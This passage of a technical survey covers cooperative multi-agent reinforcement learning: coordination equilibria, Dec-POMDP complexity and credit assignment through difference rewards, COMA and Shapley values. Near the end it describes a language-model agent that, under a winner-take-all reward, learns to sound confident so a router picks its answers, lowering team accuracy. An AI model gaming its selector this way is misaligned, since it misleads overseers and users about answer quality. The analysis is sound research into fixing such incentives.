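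Learning can also settle on a convention, but which one is unpredictable. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, ran 100 trials of a game with the same structure as the doors, in which two of the four joint actions earned 10 and the others earned 0. The learners coordinated quickly and reached each of the two equilibria in about half the trials. Robots trained in different runs may therefore not work together. If one pair has learned "robot 1 left, robot 2 right" and another pair the reverse, each pair earns 1. But if robot 1 from the first pair is matched with robot 2 from the second, both go left and collide. Garrido-Merchán recommends testing for this by pairing agents from separate runs, because the average score within each run doesn't reveal the problem.

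At least both of these equilibria are optimal. With a shared reward, every optimal joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, because if one agent could raise its own reward by changing its policy, it would raise everyone's, and the joint policy would not have been optimal. But a Nash equilibrium need not be optimal. Suppose two agents share a reward of 0 if both choose A, $K$ if both choose B, and $-P$ if they choose differently, where $K$ and $P$ are positive. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would lower the shared reward from 0 to $-P$. Its reward is $K$ below the optimum, and $K$ can be arbitrarily large.

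### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game shows how learners can end up at a poor equilibrium when there is only one optimum. Agent 1 chooses a row, agent 2 chooses a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A central controller would choose (A, A) and earn 11. Suppose instead that each agent starts by assuming that the other picks at random. For agent 1, the average rewards are −6.33 for A, −5.67 for B and 1.67 for C. For agent 2 they are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Each agent then plays its best response to what the other did last:

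1. Both begin with C, which earns 5.
2. Agent 1 switches to B, since B earns 6 against C. Agent 2 stays at C, because its other actions would earn 0 against agent 1's C. The team earns 6.
3. Agent 2 switches to B, which earns 7 against B.
4. Neither agent can gain by moving alone, so they stay at 7.

Every step raises the shared reward, but the agents stop before it reaches 11. To get there from (B, B), both would have to switch to A at once, and an agent that tries A alone lowers the shared reward by 37. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to choose either A or B, A is its best choice only if it assigns a probability above 30/41 (about 73%) to agent 2 choosing A.

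Claus and Boutilier's learners behaved the same way. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and explored less over time. Garrido-Merchán describes the underlying mechanism, relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent that averages over an exploring partner's behaviour undervalues an action that is excellent with the right partner action and terrible with the wrong one.

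The size of a reward can now determine what the team learns. If the reward for (A, A) were 50 instead of 11, A would average 6.67 for both agents, so both would start with A and stay there. The change would make no difference to a central controller, since (A, A) is the best joint action either way.

Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners, which estimate a value for each of their own actions, with joint-action learners, which observe their partner's actions, estimate a value for every joint action and track how often the partner has chosen each of its actions. Joint-action learners can learn that (A, A) gives a reward of 11. They did only slightly better than independent learners on the simple coordination game, because they still chose actions by averaging over the partner's past behaviour.

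Optimism can help agents coordinate on the best joint action. In a second game, two joint actions earned 10, a third earned 2, and the agents were penalized if each played its part of a different 10-point action. With a penalty of −10, ordinary learners sometimes settled on a joint action worth 10 and sometimes on the one worth 2. Claus and Boutilier then had joint-action learners value each action by the best reward it could bring, regardless of what the partner was likely to do. This worked badly because two equally optimistic agents could aim for different optima. When the learners weighted the best reward by the probability that the partner would play its part, they reached 10 every time. These were preliminary experiments on a tiny game, but they suggest that optimistic agents also need to consider what their partner will do.

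### When the environment is made of learners

An independent learner treats its teammates as part of the environment, which is exact only while their policies stay fixed. If those policies use finite memory, this treatment is still exact as long as the learner can see that memory and includes it in the state. If the learner can't see the memory, it faces a decision problem with hidden information.

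When teammates are learning, the same action in the same state no longer has a fixed expected reward. Suppose robot 2 goes left 90% of the time during robot 1's first 100 attempts at the doors, then learns to go left only 10% of the time during the next 100. For robot 1, the left door's expected reward was 0.1 in the first period and is 0.9 now. If robot 1 tried both doors equally often in each period and averages over all 200 attempts, it will estimate both at 0.5, and more data from the first period would make these estimates worse.

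The usual convergence proof for Q-learning assumes fixed transition probabilities and rewards, so it doesn't cover a team that learns together. A common response is to train with a centralised critic, a value estimate that takes the joint action as input. This removes the problem in the door example, because the joint action "left and right" always earns 1, no matter how often robot 2 goes left. But in a longer task, the value of a joint action also depends on what the robots will do afterwards, and Garrido-Merchán points out that this keeps changing while they learn.

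A guarantee survives in the simplest case, repeated games with a single state and a shared reward. Claus and Boutilier give a theorem, supported by an informal argument, that both kinds of learner almost surely end up playing an equilibrium in these games. Each agent has to keep trying all its actions but explore ever more rarely, and its learning rate has to fall at a suitable pace. As exploration declines, each agent's environment becomes nearly fixed again. This decline also makes a bad equilibrium hard to leave, and Claus and Boutilier warn that convergence may be too slow to be useful in complicated games. Large teams have still trained successfully on a shared reward, but the single-agent guarantee doesn't explain their success.

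### When each agent sees something different

So far every agent has seen the whole state. Without that assumption, a team with a shared reward faces a Dec-POMDP:

$$(N, S, A_1, \dots, A_n, P, R, O_1, \dots, O_n, Z, T)$$

Here $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $Z(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability of the joint observation $\mathbf{o} = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ when joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads to state $s'$. The objective is to maximise the team's expected total reward over $T$ steps. Agent $i$ must base its action on its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions.

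With one agent this is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent can replace its history with a belief, which is a probability for each state. The same behaviour is optimal after any two histories that lead to the same belief, so the agent again faces an MDP, with beliefs in place of states. With several agents, a belief about the state is not enough to replace an agent's history.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which a victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each of two rescuers receives a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, and each then enters a door. (Here both rescuers can fit through the same door.) They score 10 if both choose the victim's door, −10 if both choose the other, and a penalty $p$ if they split up. Before they act, the probabilities are:

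| Signals (rescuer 1, rescuer 2) | Victim on the left | Victim on the right |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| left, right | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| right, left | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| right, right | 0.02 | 0.32 |

If both follow their signals, they choose the right door together with probability 0.64, the wrong door together with probability 0.04, and different doors with probability 0.32. Their expected score is

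$$0.64 \times 10 - 0.04 \times 10 + 0.32\,p = 6 + 0.32\,p$$

With $p = -2$ this is 5.36, the best they can do. With $p = -20$ it is −0.4, and they do better by ignoring their signals and always entering the same door, which averages 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases. A controller that saw both signals would score 6 whatever the penalty, because it would always send both rescuers to the same door.

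A rescuer with a left signal believes that the victim is on the left with probability 0.8. To decide whether to go left, it also needs the probability that its partner will go left. If the partner follows its signal, that probability is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If the partner always goes right, it is 0. The first rescuer's belief about the victim is 0.8 in both cases, so that belief isn't enough to choose an action. The rescuer must also consider what its partner has seen and how the partner will respond, and the partner must do the same. Over several steps, this leads to beliefs about the other's beliefs, with no general limit on how deeply they nest.

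With a finite horizon, some optimal joint policy is still deterministic, as it is for a lone agent. If the other agents keep their policies, agent 1 gains nothing by randomising, for the same reason as a lone agent, so some deterministic policy does at least as well. Replacing each agent's policy in turn this way makes the whole joint policy deterministic without lowering the expected reward. For two robots that toss coins to choose between the doors, this fixes one robot's door and sends the other to the opposite one. The argument requires that the agents may run different policies, so it doesn't apply to robots that must run identical programs on identical observations.

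### How hard is it to find the best joint policy?

For a finite horizon, a useful way to compare the models is to ask how hard it is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given reward. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved the answer for Dec-POMDPs, and cite earlier results for the single-agent models:

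| Model | Complexity | What this means for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | Polynomial time is enough |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | Probably no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete | Certainly no polynomial-time algorithm, and probably no exponential-time one |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. The Dec-POMDP result assumes a horizon shorter than the number of states.

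Counting policies gives a sense of the difficulty. Suppose two agents each have two actions and receive one of two observations after each step. Over three steps, each agent needs an action for $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ possible observation histories, so it has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies, and the pair has $128^2 = 16{,}384$ joint policies. With four steps the pair has about a billion, and with five about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$.

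A large number of policies doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since an algorithm might not need to check most of them. Bernstein and colleagues rule this out by turning a known NEXP-complete problem into a Dec-POMDP. That problem is to decide whether square tiles of given types can cover a huge grid so that neighbouring tiles match. In the Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two positions at random and reveals one to each agent, and each agent then names a tile type for its position. The team scores 0 if the two answers could belong to the same valid tiling and −1 if they couldn't. For example, agents shown the same position must name the same tile type to score 0.

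Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so each agent's policy has to fix a tile type for every position on the grid. The team can guarantee a score of 0 only if both policies describe the same valid tiling, so deciding whether such policies exist solves the tiling problem. A controller that saw both positions would face a much easier problem, because it could choose its answers separately for each pair.

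The problem is hard even if the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed, in a longer paper also called *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, that it is NEXP-hard for two agents in this case.

Some restrictions make the problem easier. If each agent fully observes its own part of the world, and the agents affect one another only through the shared reward, the problem is NP-complete, according to Garrido-Merchán's survey of these results. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify other restricted classes, including some that can be solved in polynomial time. Adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they considered. A channel that shared every observation instantly and without penalty would turn a Dec-POMDP into a POMDP, but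 if messages are limited or carry a penalty, the agents still have to decide separately what is worth sending.

### Two ways back to a single decision-maker

Dec-POMDPs are hard, but they can still be rewritten exactly as problems for one decision-maker. The decision-maker chooses a rule for each agent, rather than an action, and the rule tells the agent how to act on what it alone has seen.

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) treats the decision-maker as an imaginary coordinator who knows only what every agent knows. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a function from the agent's private information to an action. Each rescuer has four possible prescriptions: follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left or always go right. The coordinator compares the 16 pairs and finds that "follow, follow" is best for $p = -2$, while "always left, always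 left" is one of the best for $p = -20$.

The coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the world's state and the agents' private information. An optimal solution gives the agents an optimal joint policy, so the reduction preserves the best achievable value and allows the use of dynamic programming. The agents don't need a real coordinator at run time, since each can work out the same prescriptions from the common information, provided they all break ties in the same way.

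More common information makes the coordinator's problem easier and can improve the result. Suppose rescuer 1's signal is public. Both rescuers can then follow it, and they score $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ whatever the penalty. A controller that sees both signals would score the same. For each public signal, rescuer 1 has only two possible prescriptions, so the coordinator compares 8 pairs instead of 16.

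The number of prescriptions limits this method. An agent with $|A_i|$ actions and $m$ possible pieces of private information has $|A_i|^m$ prescriptions. In Garrido-Merchán's example, three agents each have four actions and eight possible private observations. Each agent therefore has 65,536 prescriptions, which makes about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations for a single step. The method is therefore practical mainly when most of what the agents see is public.

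If the agents share no observations at all, the planner can use an occupancy state instead. This is a probability distribution over the world's state and all the agents' histories together:

$$\xi_t(s, h_1, \dots, h_n) = \Pr(s_t = s,\ h_{1,t} = h_1,\ \dots,\ h_{n,t} = h_n)$$

The table of the rescuers' signals is an occupancy state with eight entries. At each step the planner gives every agent a decision rule that maps each possible history to an action. It plans before anyone acts and receives no observations, so it can calculate the next occupancy state with certainty. The planning problem is therefore an MDP with deterministic transitions, whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are joint decision rules.

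Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin explain in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models* that an optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the original team. For any fixed plan, the expected return is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the occupancy state, so the optimal value is the highest of a finite number of linear functions. POMDPs have the same property, and planners can therefore adapt POMDP algorithms that use the value at one point to estimate values at others. Dibangoye and colleagues report impressive results for one such algorithm on medium-sized problems, but say that scaling it up remains a serious challenge.

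This is because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of signals. If the two rescuers each received ten signals in turn, there would be $4^{10}$ pairs of signal histories, and the occupancy state would need about 2.1 million entries. One rescuer's decision rule would have to cover 1,024 histories, so there would be $2^{1024}$ possible rules, or about $10^{308}$. A better translation can't avoid this kind of growth in general. Garrido-Merchán notes that no polynomial-time method can turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of polynomial size unless PSPACE and NEXP are the same class, which few complexity theorists expect.

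The planner also needs the transition and observation probabilities to calculate an occupancy state, so a team that must learn them from experience can't use the method directly. Garrido-Merchán lists as an open problem whether agents could learn a substitute from interaction alone, with a guaranteed limit on the value lost.

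## How can each agent be paid for its own part without changing the goal?

Even when every agent sees the whole state, a shared reward can be hard to learn from because it depends on every agent's actions. Suppose a hundred robots face fifty copies of the two-door wall, one pair to a wall, and the shared reward is the number of pairs that get through. Robot 1's partner always goes right, so robot 1 adds 1 to the reward by going left. The robots in the other 49 pairs choose doors by coin toss, so each pair gets through half the time, and the number of these pairs that get through has a standard deviation of 3.5. If robot 1 tries each door 98 times and compares the average rewards, the standard error of the difference is still 0.5, half the effect of going left. The number of trials robot 1 needs grows in proportion to the number of other pairs.

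Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's behaviour contributed to a group outcome. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA treated it as a problem of reward design. They asked how to turn a group's reward into individual rewards that each agent can realistically hope to maximise, and that also maximise the group's reward when all the agents pursue them.

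### Alignment and learnability

Write $G(a_i, a_{-i})$ for the group's reward when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others take $a_{-i}$. Agent $i$'s individual reward $g_i$ is aligned if, for every pair of actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$ and whatever the others do,

$$g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) > g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad G(a_i, a_{-i}) > G(a_i', a_{-i})$$

Wolpert and Tumer's word for this is "factored". The shared reward is aligned, since it is $G$ itself.

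Their other requirement is learnability, which measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own action relative to everyone else's. Robot 1's own choice changes the shared reward by 1, while the luck of the other pairs changes it by about 3.5. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio that worsens as the group grows.

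The two requirements conflict. A reward of 1 for going left is perfectly learnable because no other robot affects it, but it is not aligned because left is the wrong door whenever the partner also goes left. Any aligned reward for robot 1 has to depend on its partner's action, but it need not depend on the other 98 robots.

### Difference rewards

There is a simple way to remove the others' part. Take the group's reward and subtract any term $D$ that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action:

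$$g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - D(a_{-i})$$

If agent $i$ switches from $a_i'$ to $a_i$ while the others keep their actions, $D$ cancels:

$$g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i', a_{-i})$$

An agent's gain from any change equals the group's gain, so $g_i$ is aligned for any choice of $D$. The designer can therefore choose the $D$ that cancels the most noise.

Wolpert and Tumer proposed two choices. The Wonderful Life utility is the difference reward already described, which subtracts the group's reward under a fixed default action $c_i$. The name comes from Frank Capra's film, whose hero sees what his town would have been like without him. The Aristocrat utility subtracts the average over agent $i$'s possible actions, so it compares the agent's action with its average one:

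$$\text{WLU}_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}), \qquad \text{AU}_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_b f(b)\, G(b, a_{-i})$$

Here $f(b)$ is the weight given to action $b$. For robot 1 at its own wall, with left as the default for the Wonderful Life utility and equal weights for the Aristocrat utility, the rewards are:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Group reward from this wall | Wonderful Life | Aristocrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
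| left | right | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| right | right | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| left | left | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| right | left | 1 | 1 | ½ |

For each choice by robot 2, robot 1's better door earns 1 more than its worse door in all three columns. With fifty walls, the rewards from the other 49 walls appear in both terms of each utility, so they cancel. If its partner always goes right, robot 1 can now find the better door by trying each one once.

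Under some simplifying assumptions, the Aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of any reward of this form, but its average can be hard to compute. Tumer and Wolpert compared the utilities on a problem where each agent decides whether to include one faulty sensor in a set, and the group's goal is for the included sensors' errors to cancel. With 100 agents, those trained on the shared reward had difficulty learning, while those trained on the Aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 agents, the Aristocrat utility beat a greedy search by up to a factor of twenty. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents pack one item each into as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with the Wonderful Life utility used an average of 3.3 bins, compared with 7.8 for agents with the shared reward.

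Difference rewards preserve every agent's gain from switching, so they also preserve every equilibrium, including the bad ones. In the climbing game, suppose the default is C. At (B, B), agent 1 gets $7 - 0 = 7$, and switching to A would give it $-30 - 0 = -30$, so it stays at B, just as it would under the shared reward.

### Why not just divide the reward?

A designer might prefer to split the group's reward into shares that add up to $G$. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, 168 agents each choose a night of the week to visit a bar. In one version only one night counts, and if $y$ agents come that night the group earns $7y\,e^{-y/6}$, which is highest when six agents come.

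Suppose six agents have come and a seventh is deciding whether to join them. If the visitors share the reward equally, the seventh would get about 2.18, and it gets nothing on any other night, so it comes. But its visit lowers the group's reward from 15.45 to 15.26. Each later agent faces the same choice, until all 168 come and the group earns almost nothing. The Wonderful Life utility, with staying at home as the default, gives the sixth visitor 0.24 and the seventh −0.19, so the seventh stays away.

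In simulations, equal shares gave poor results that worsened over time. The shared reward and the Wonderful Life utility both reached the optimum, but the shared reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the Wonderful Life utility. When all seven nights counted equally, the shared reward took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long.

### When an action has later consequences

So far each agent has made a single choice. In a Markov game, each agent's action also affects which states the group reaches, and extending difference rewards in the obvious way can then leave an agent's reward misaligned with the group's goal.

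Suppose agent 1's first move leads to state A or state B. In A, the group earns 10 whatever agent 1 does next. In B, the group earns 5 if agent 1 works and 0 if agent 1 idles. The first move earns nothing, and there is no discounting. The designer computes a difference reward at each step, with idling as the default. In A, agent 1 gets $10 - 10 = 0$, because the group would have earned 10 anyway. In B, agent 1 gets $5 - 0 = 5$ for working. Agent 1 therefore chooses B, and the group earns 5 instead of 10.

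The sum of these rewards shows what went wrong:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left[ R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) - R\big(s_t, (c_i, a_{-i,t})\big) \right]$$

The subtracted term leaves out agent $i$'s current action but still depends on the state $s_t$, which agent $i$'s earlier actions helped produce. Agent 1 gets no credit for reaching A because the calculation takes A as given.

To restore alignment, the designer can compute the difference on the whole return, with a default policy $c_i$ that covers every step, including the first:

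$$g_i(\pi) = V^{(\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i})}(s_0) - V^{(c_i,\, \pi_{-i})}(s_0)$$

Now the subtracted term doesn't depend on anything agent $i$ does, so the earlier derivation applies with policies in place of actions. If the default is to move to A and idle there, its return is 10:

| Agent 1's behaviour | Group's return | Difference at each step, summed | Difference on the whole return |
|---|---|---|---|
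| Move to A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to B and work | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Move to B and idle | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The last column ranks the three behaviours correctly. With a different default, all three numbers would shift by the same amount.

This repair requires knowing how the rest of the run would have gone under the default, which usually means simulating it again for each agent. Wolpert and colleagues avoided this by defining alignment over whole histories and computing the subtracted term with everything agent $i$ can influence, at any time, replaced by a fixed value. The altered history does not have to be possible, so no new simulation is needed, but the designer has to know what the agent can influence. In the two-step example, agent 1 influences everything that matters, so the subtracted term is a constant and the agent effectively receives the shared reward. The method removes a lot of noise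 only when each agent influences a small part of the system. In the bar problem, an agent's choices mostly affect its own later choices, so a difference computed week by week works well.

### Credit from a learned value

Many learning methods use policy gradients, which change an agent's policy directly. Let $\theta_i$ be the numbers that determine agent $i$'s policy. After agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, the method makes that action more probable if a signal $X_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative:

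$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\, X_i\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $X_i$ is the group's return from that point on, the average update points in the direction that raises the group's expected return fastest. Subtracting a baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on $a_i$ leaves this average unchanged, because the action probabilities always add up to 1:

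$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\; b = b\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s) = b\, \nabla_{\theta_i} 1 = 0$$

This is the counterpart, for learning by gradients, of the cancellation that makes difference rewards aligned. (Shaping potentials also aim to speed up learning without changing the goal, but they do it by adding differences between states.)

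Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used this to take later consequences into account. In their method, COMA, a centralised critic estimates $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, the long-run return from a joint action. Each agent's signal is that value minus its average over the agent's own alternatives:

$$X_i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid s)\, Q\big(s, (b, a_{-i})\big)$$

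This has the form of the Aristocrat utility, applied to the long-run value instead of the immediate reward. Suppose agent 1 currently moves to A and B equally often and always works in B. Moving to A has a value of 10 and moving to B has a value of 5, so the average is 7.5. The signal is therefore 2.5 for A and −2.5 for B, and agent 1 learns to choose A.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, which they could not rewind to simulate a default action. Over 35 runs in each of four scenarios, agents trained with COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of their battles on average. Agents trained with the same kind of critic but one baseline for the whole team won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. Some large teams have since trained well without individual credit, so these gains don't show that it is always necessary.

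The critic can also limit performance, since it has to learn the long-run value of joint actions while every agent's policy is changing. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) found in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that teams of five or eight agents chasing a prey did worse with COMA than with independent learners. They proposed computing the difference on the immediate reward, which is easier to estimate, and summing these differences over time. They proved that this leaves the average update unchanged.

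The proof has a gap, which the two-step example exposes. It treats the later subtracted terms as independent of the agent's present action, although that action affects which states come later. Suppose agent 1 works in B with probability $p$. The subtracted average there is $5p$, so working earns $5 - 5p$ and idling earns $-5p$. Weighted by their probabilities, these come to zero:

$$p(5 - 5p) + (1 - p)(-5p) = 0$$

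The difference reward in A is also zero, so on average agent 1 gets no signal about its first move, although A is worth $10 - 5p$ more to the group. In general, later difference rewards always average zero under the agent's current policy, which leaves, on average, only a signal about the immediate reward. Castellini and colleagues' method still did well in their experiments. In one of the two tasks, the group's reward at every step depended on how close the agents were to a set of landmarks, so looking only one step ahead could help them considerably.

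### When only one agent's answer counts

Teams of language models raise the credit problem in a new form. Several models may answer the same question, and a program called a router picks one answer to use. Only that answer receives a reward. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) compares ways of training the models from this one reward.

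One common rule, winner-take-all, gives the reward only to the agent whose answer the router picked. In Ben-Gal and Tong's example, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1. Agent 1's contribution is the change in the expected reward from having agent 1 in the system, compared with always using agent 2's answer:

| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Shared reward, on average | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
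|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| correct | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong | correct | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Each winner-take-all payment is the sum of the last two columns, which show what agent 1 contributes and what it takes from agent 2. When both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing but still receives 0.8.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the same thing happens to the gradient. Let $U_i$ be agent $i$'s expected reward under winner-take-all. Exactly one agent receives the reward each time, so the system's expected reward is $J = \sum_j U_j$. Winner-take-all moves agent $i$ in the direction that raises $U_i$, when it should raise $J$. The bias is the difference:

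$$\nabla_{\theta_i} U_i - \nabla_{\theta_i} J = -\nabla_{\theta_i} \sum_{j \ne i} U_j$$

For example, suppose agent 2 is right 70% of the time and agent 1 can write in two styles. Its plain answers are right 60% of the time, and the router picks them 50% of the time. Its confident answers are right 50% of the time, but the router picks them 80% of the time. (Assume that within each style, the router is no more likely to pick a correct answer than a wrong one.) Under winner-take-all, agent 1's average reward is 0.30 for the plain style and 0.40 for the confident one, so it learns to sound confident. The system's accuracy falls from $0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.65$ to $0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.54$. This is the bar problem again, since the agents' shares add up to the group's reward but an agent can raise its own share by lowering the others'. The bias disappears if the router's choice doesn't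 depend on the answers, because agent 1 then can't get picked more often by changing its style.

The shared reward has no such bias. Subtracting a baseline from it adds none, provided that, for a given question, the baseline's expected value is the same whatever answer the agent gives. This holds even if the baseline predicts the reward poorly. A better prediction reduces noise but doesn't change the average update, so contribution signals of this kind can improve on the shared reward only by being less noisy.

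### Why one number per agent is not enough

Ben-Gal and Tong also ask whether each agent could have a single contribution that holds whoever else is present. Let $v(S)$ be the value that a group $S$ produces, with $v = 0$ for the empty group. The aim is to find numbers $\Delta_i$ such that

$$\sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i = v(S) \quad \text{for every group } S$$

Suppose two robots can lift a crate worth 1 together but neither can lift it alone. Each robot's number must be 0, because each produces nothing alone, but the two numbers must also add up to 1. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that such numbers exist only when agents never interact, meaning that each agent adds the same value whichever others are present. Otherwise an agent's contribution has to depend on the group it joins:

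$$\Delta_{i \mid S} = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the group could form. The first robot to join contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each robot joins first in one order and second in the other, so each gets ½. These shares add up to 1, the value of the full group, while the robots' difference rewards add up to 2, because removing either robot loses the whole crate.

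Adding up doesn't guarantee alignment here either. Suppose robot 2 is already heading for the left door. Alone, robot 1 would earn 3 by going left and 0 by going right. Together the robots earn 0 if robot 1 also goes left and 1 if it goes right. If robot 2 would earn $k$ alone, robot 1's Shapley value is

$$\text{left: } \tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 (0 - k) = 1.5 - \tfrac{k}{2}, \qquad \text{right: } \tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 (1 - k) = 0.5 - \tfrac{k}{2}$$

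The Shapley value leads robot 1 to prefer left, although the team does better if it goes right. This happens because half of the value comes from an imaginary situation in which robot 2 is absent. Ben-Gal and Tong show that contributions, and Shapley values built from them, are safe for training if absent agents are replaced by an average over their current behavior. If absent agents are deleted instead, only the contribution to the full team is guaranteed to be safe.

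### When is a contribution signal less noisy?

For signals made of the reward minus a baseline, plus any estimation error, Ben-Gal and Tong split the variance of agent $i$'s update into three parts:

$$\text{variance} = \text{floor} + \mathbb{E}\left[\bar\omega_i\,(\beta - B^*)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\omega_i\, \zeta^2\right]$$

The floor is the same for all these signals. In the middle term, $\beta$ is the baseline and $B^*$ is the best baseline that uses only the question and the other agents' answers. In the last term, $\zeta$ is the random error that remains once all the answers are known, such as error from the router's random choice of answer. The weight $\omega_i$ is the squared length of $\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i$, and $\bar\omega_i$ is its average for the question.

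Suppose both weights are 1 and the best baseline is always 0.6. The shared reward has a baseline of 0, so its middle term is 0.36. A baseline of 0.5 reduces the middle term to 0.01, so it is worth using unless estimating it adds more than 0.35 to the last term.

Estimation can add far more than that. An answer's reward is known only when the router picks that answer, so Ben-Gal and Tong divide the reward by the probability of the pick to estimate an agent's contribution without bias. If the router picks an answer 2% of the time, its reward is multiplied by 50 whenever it is picked.

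The effect was measured with three agents built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, answering school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Early in training, updates based on the estimated contribution were 1.9 times as noisy as those based on the shared reward. After training, when the router was more confident and some picks were rare, they were 15.4 times as noisy. With the exact contribution, the ratios would have been only 0.26 and 0.48, so estimation caused nearly all of the problem. A hybrid signal that avoids the division and uses agreement between answers to predict which are correct lowered the ratios to 0.66 and 0.80.

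That advantage depends on the training method. GRPO, a common method for training language models, divides each agent's signals by their standard deviation, which scales a signal that varies little back up. With this step, the hybrid signal was 1.92 times as noisy as the shared reward.

### Do quieter signals train better teams?

Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams of three agents seven times with each reward signal, for 500 updates, and tested the agents on 1,319 problems. The agents' average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid signal and 3.4 with the estimated contribution. These differences were within the variation between runs. All four predictions that Ben-Gal and Tong had registered about training failed.

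They expected a larger effect in bigger teams, where more agents add noise to the shared reward. Before training nine-agent teams, they ran a router that picks at random and measured the noise in a contribution estimate based on agreement between answers. For one of the agents' roles, the estimate's noise was 0.41 times that of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine.

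Each nine-agent team had three untrained agents and three identical copies of each of two others. Within each set of copies, one learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the estimated contribution. The copies had the same starting weights and saw the same problems, picked answers and rewards, so the team's luck affected them equally. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

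| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.00001 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

The preregistered main test used the three lowest learning rates. The copy trained on its estimated contribution beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons ($p = 0.000075$). It also tolerated twice the learning rate. At 0.00002, four of the ten copies trained on the shared reward collapsed, losing more than five points of accuracy, while none of those trained on contributions did. When each signal was used at its own best rate, the copies trained on contributions gained 5.5 points more, though the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20.

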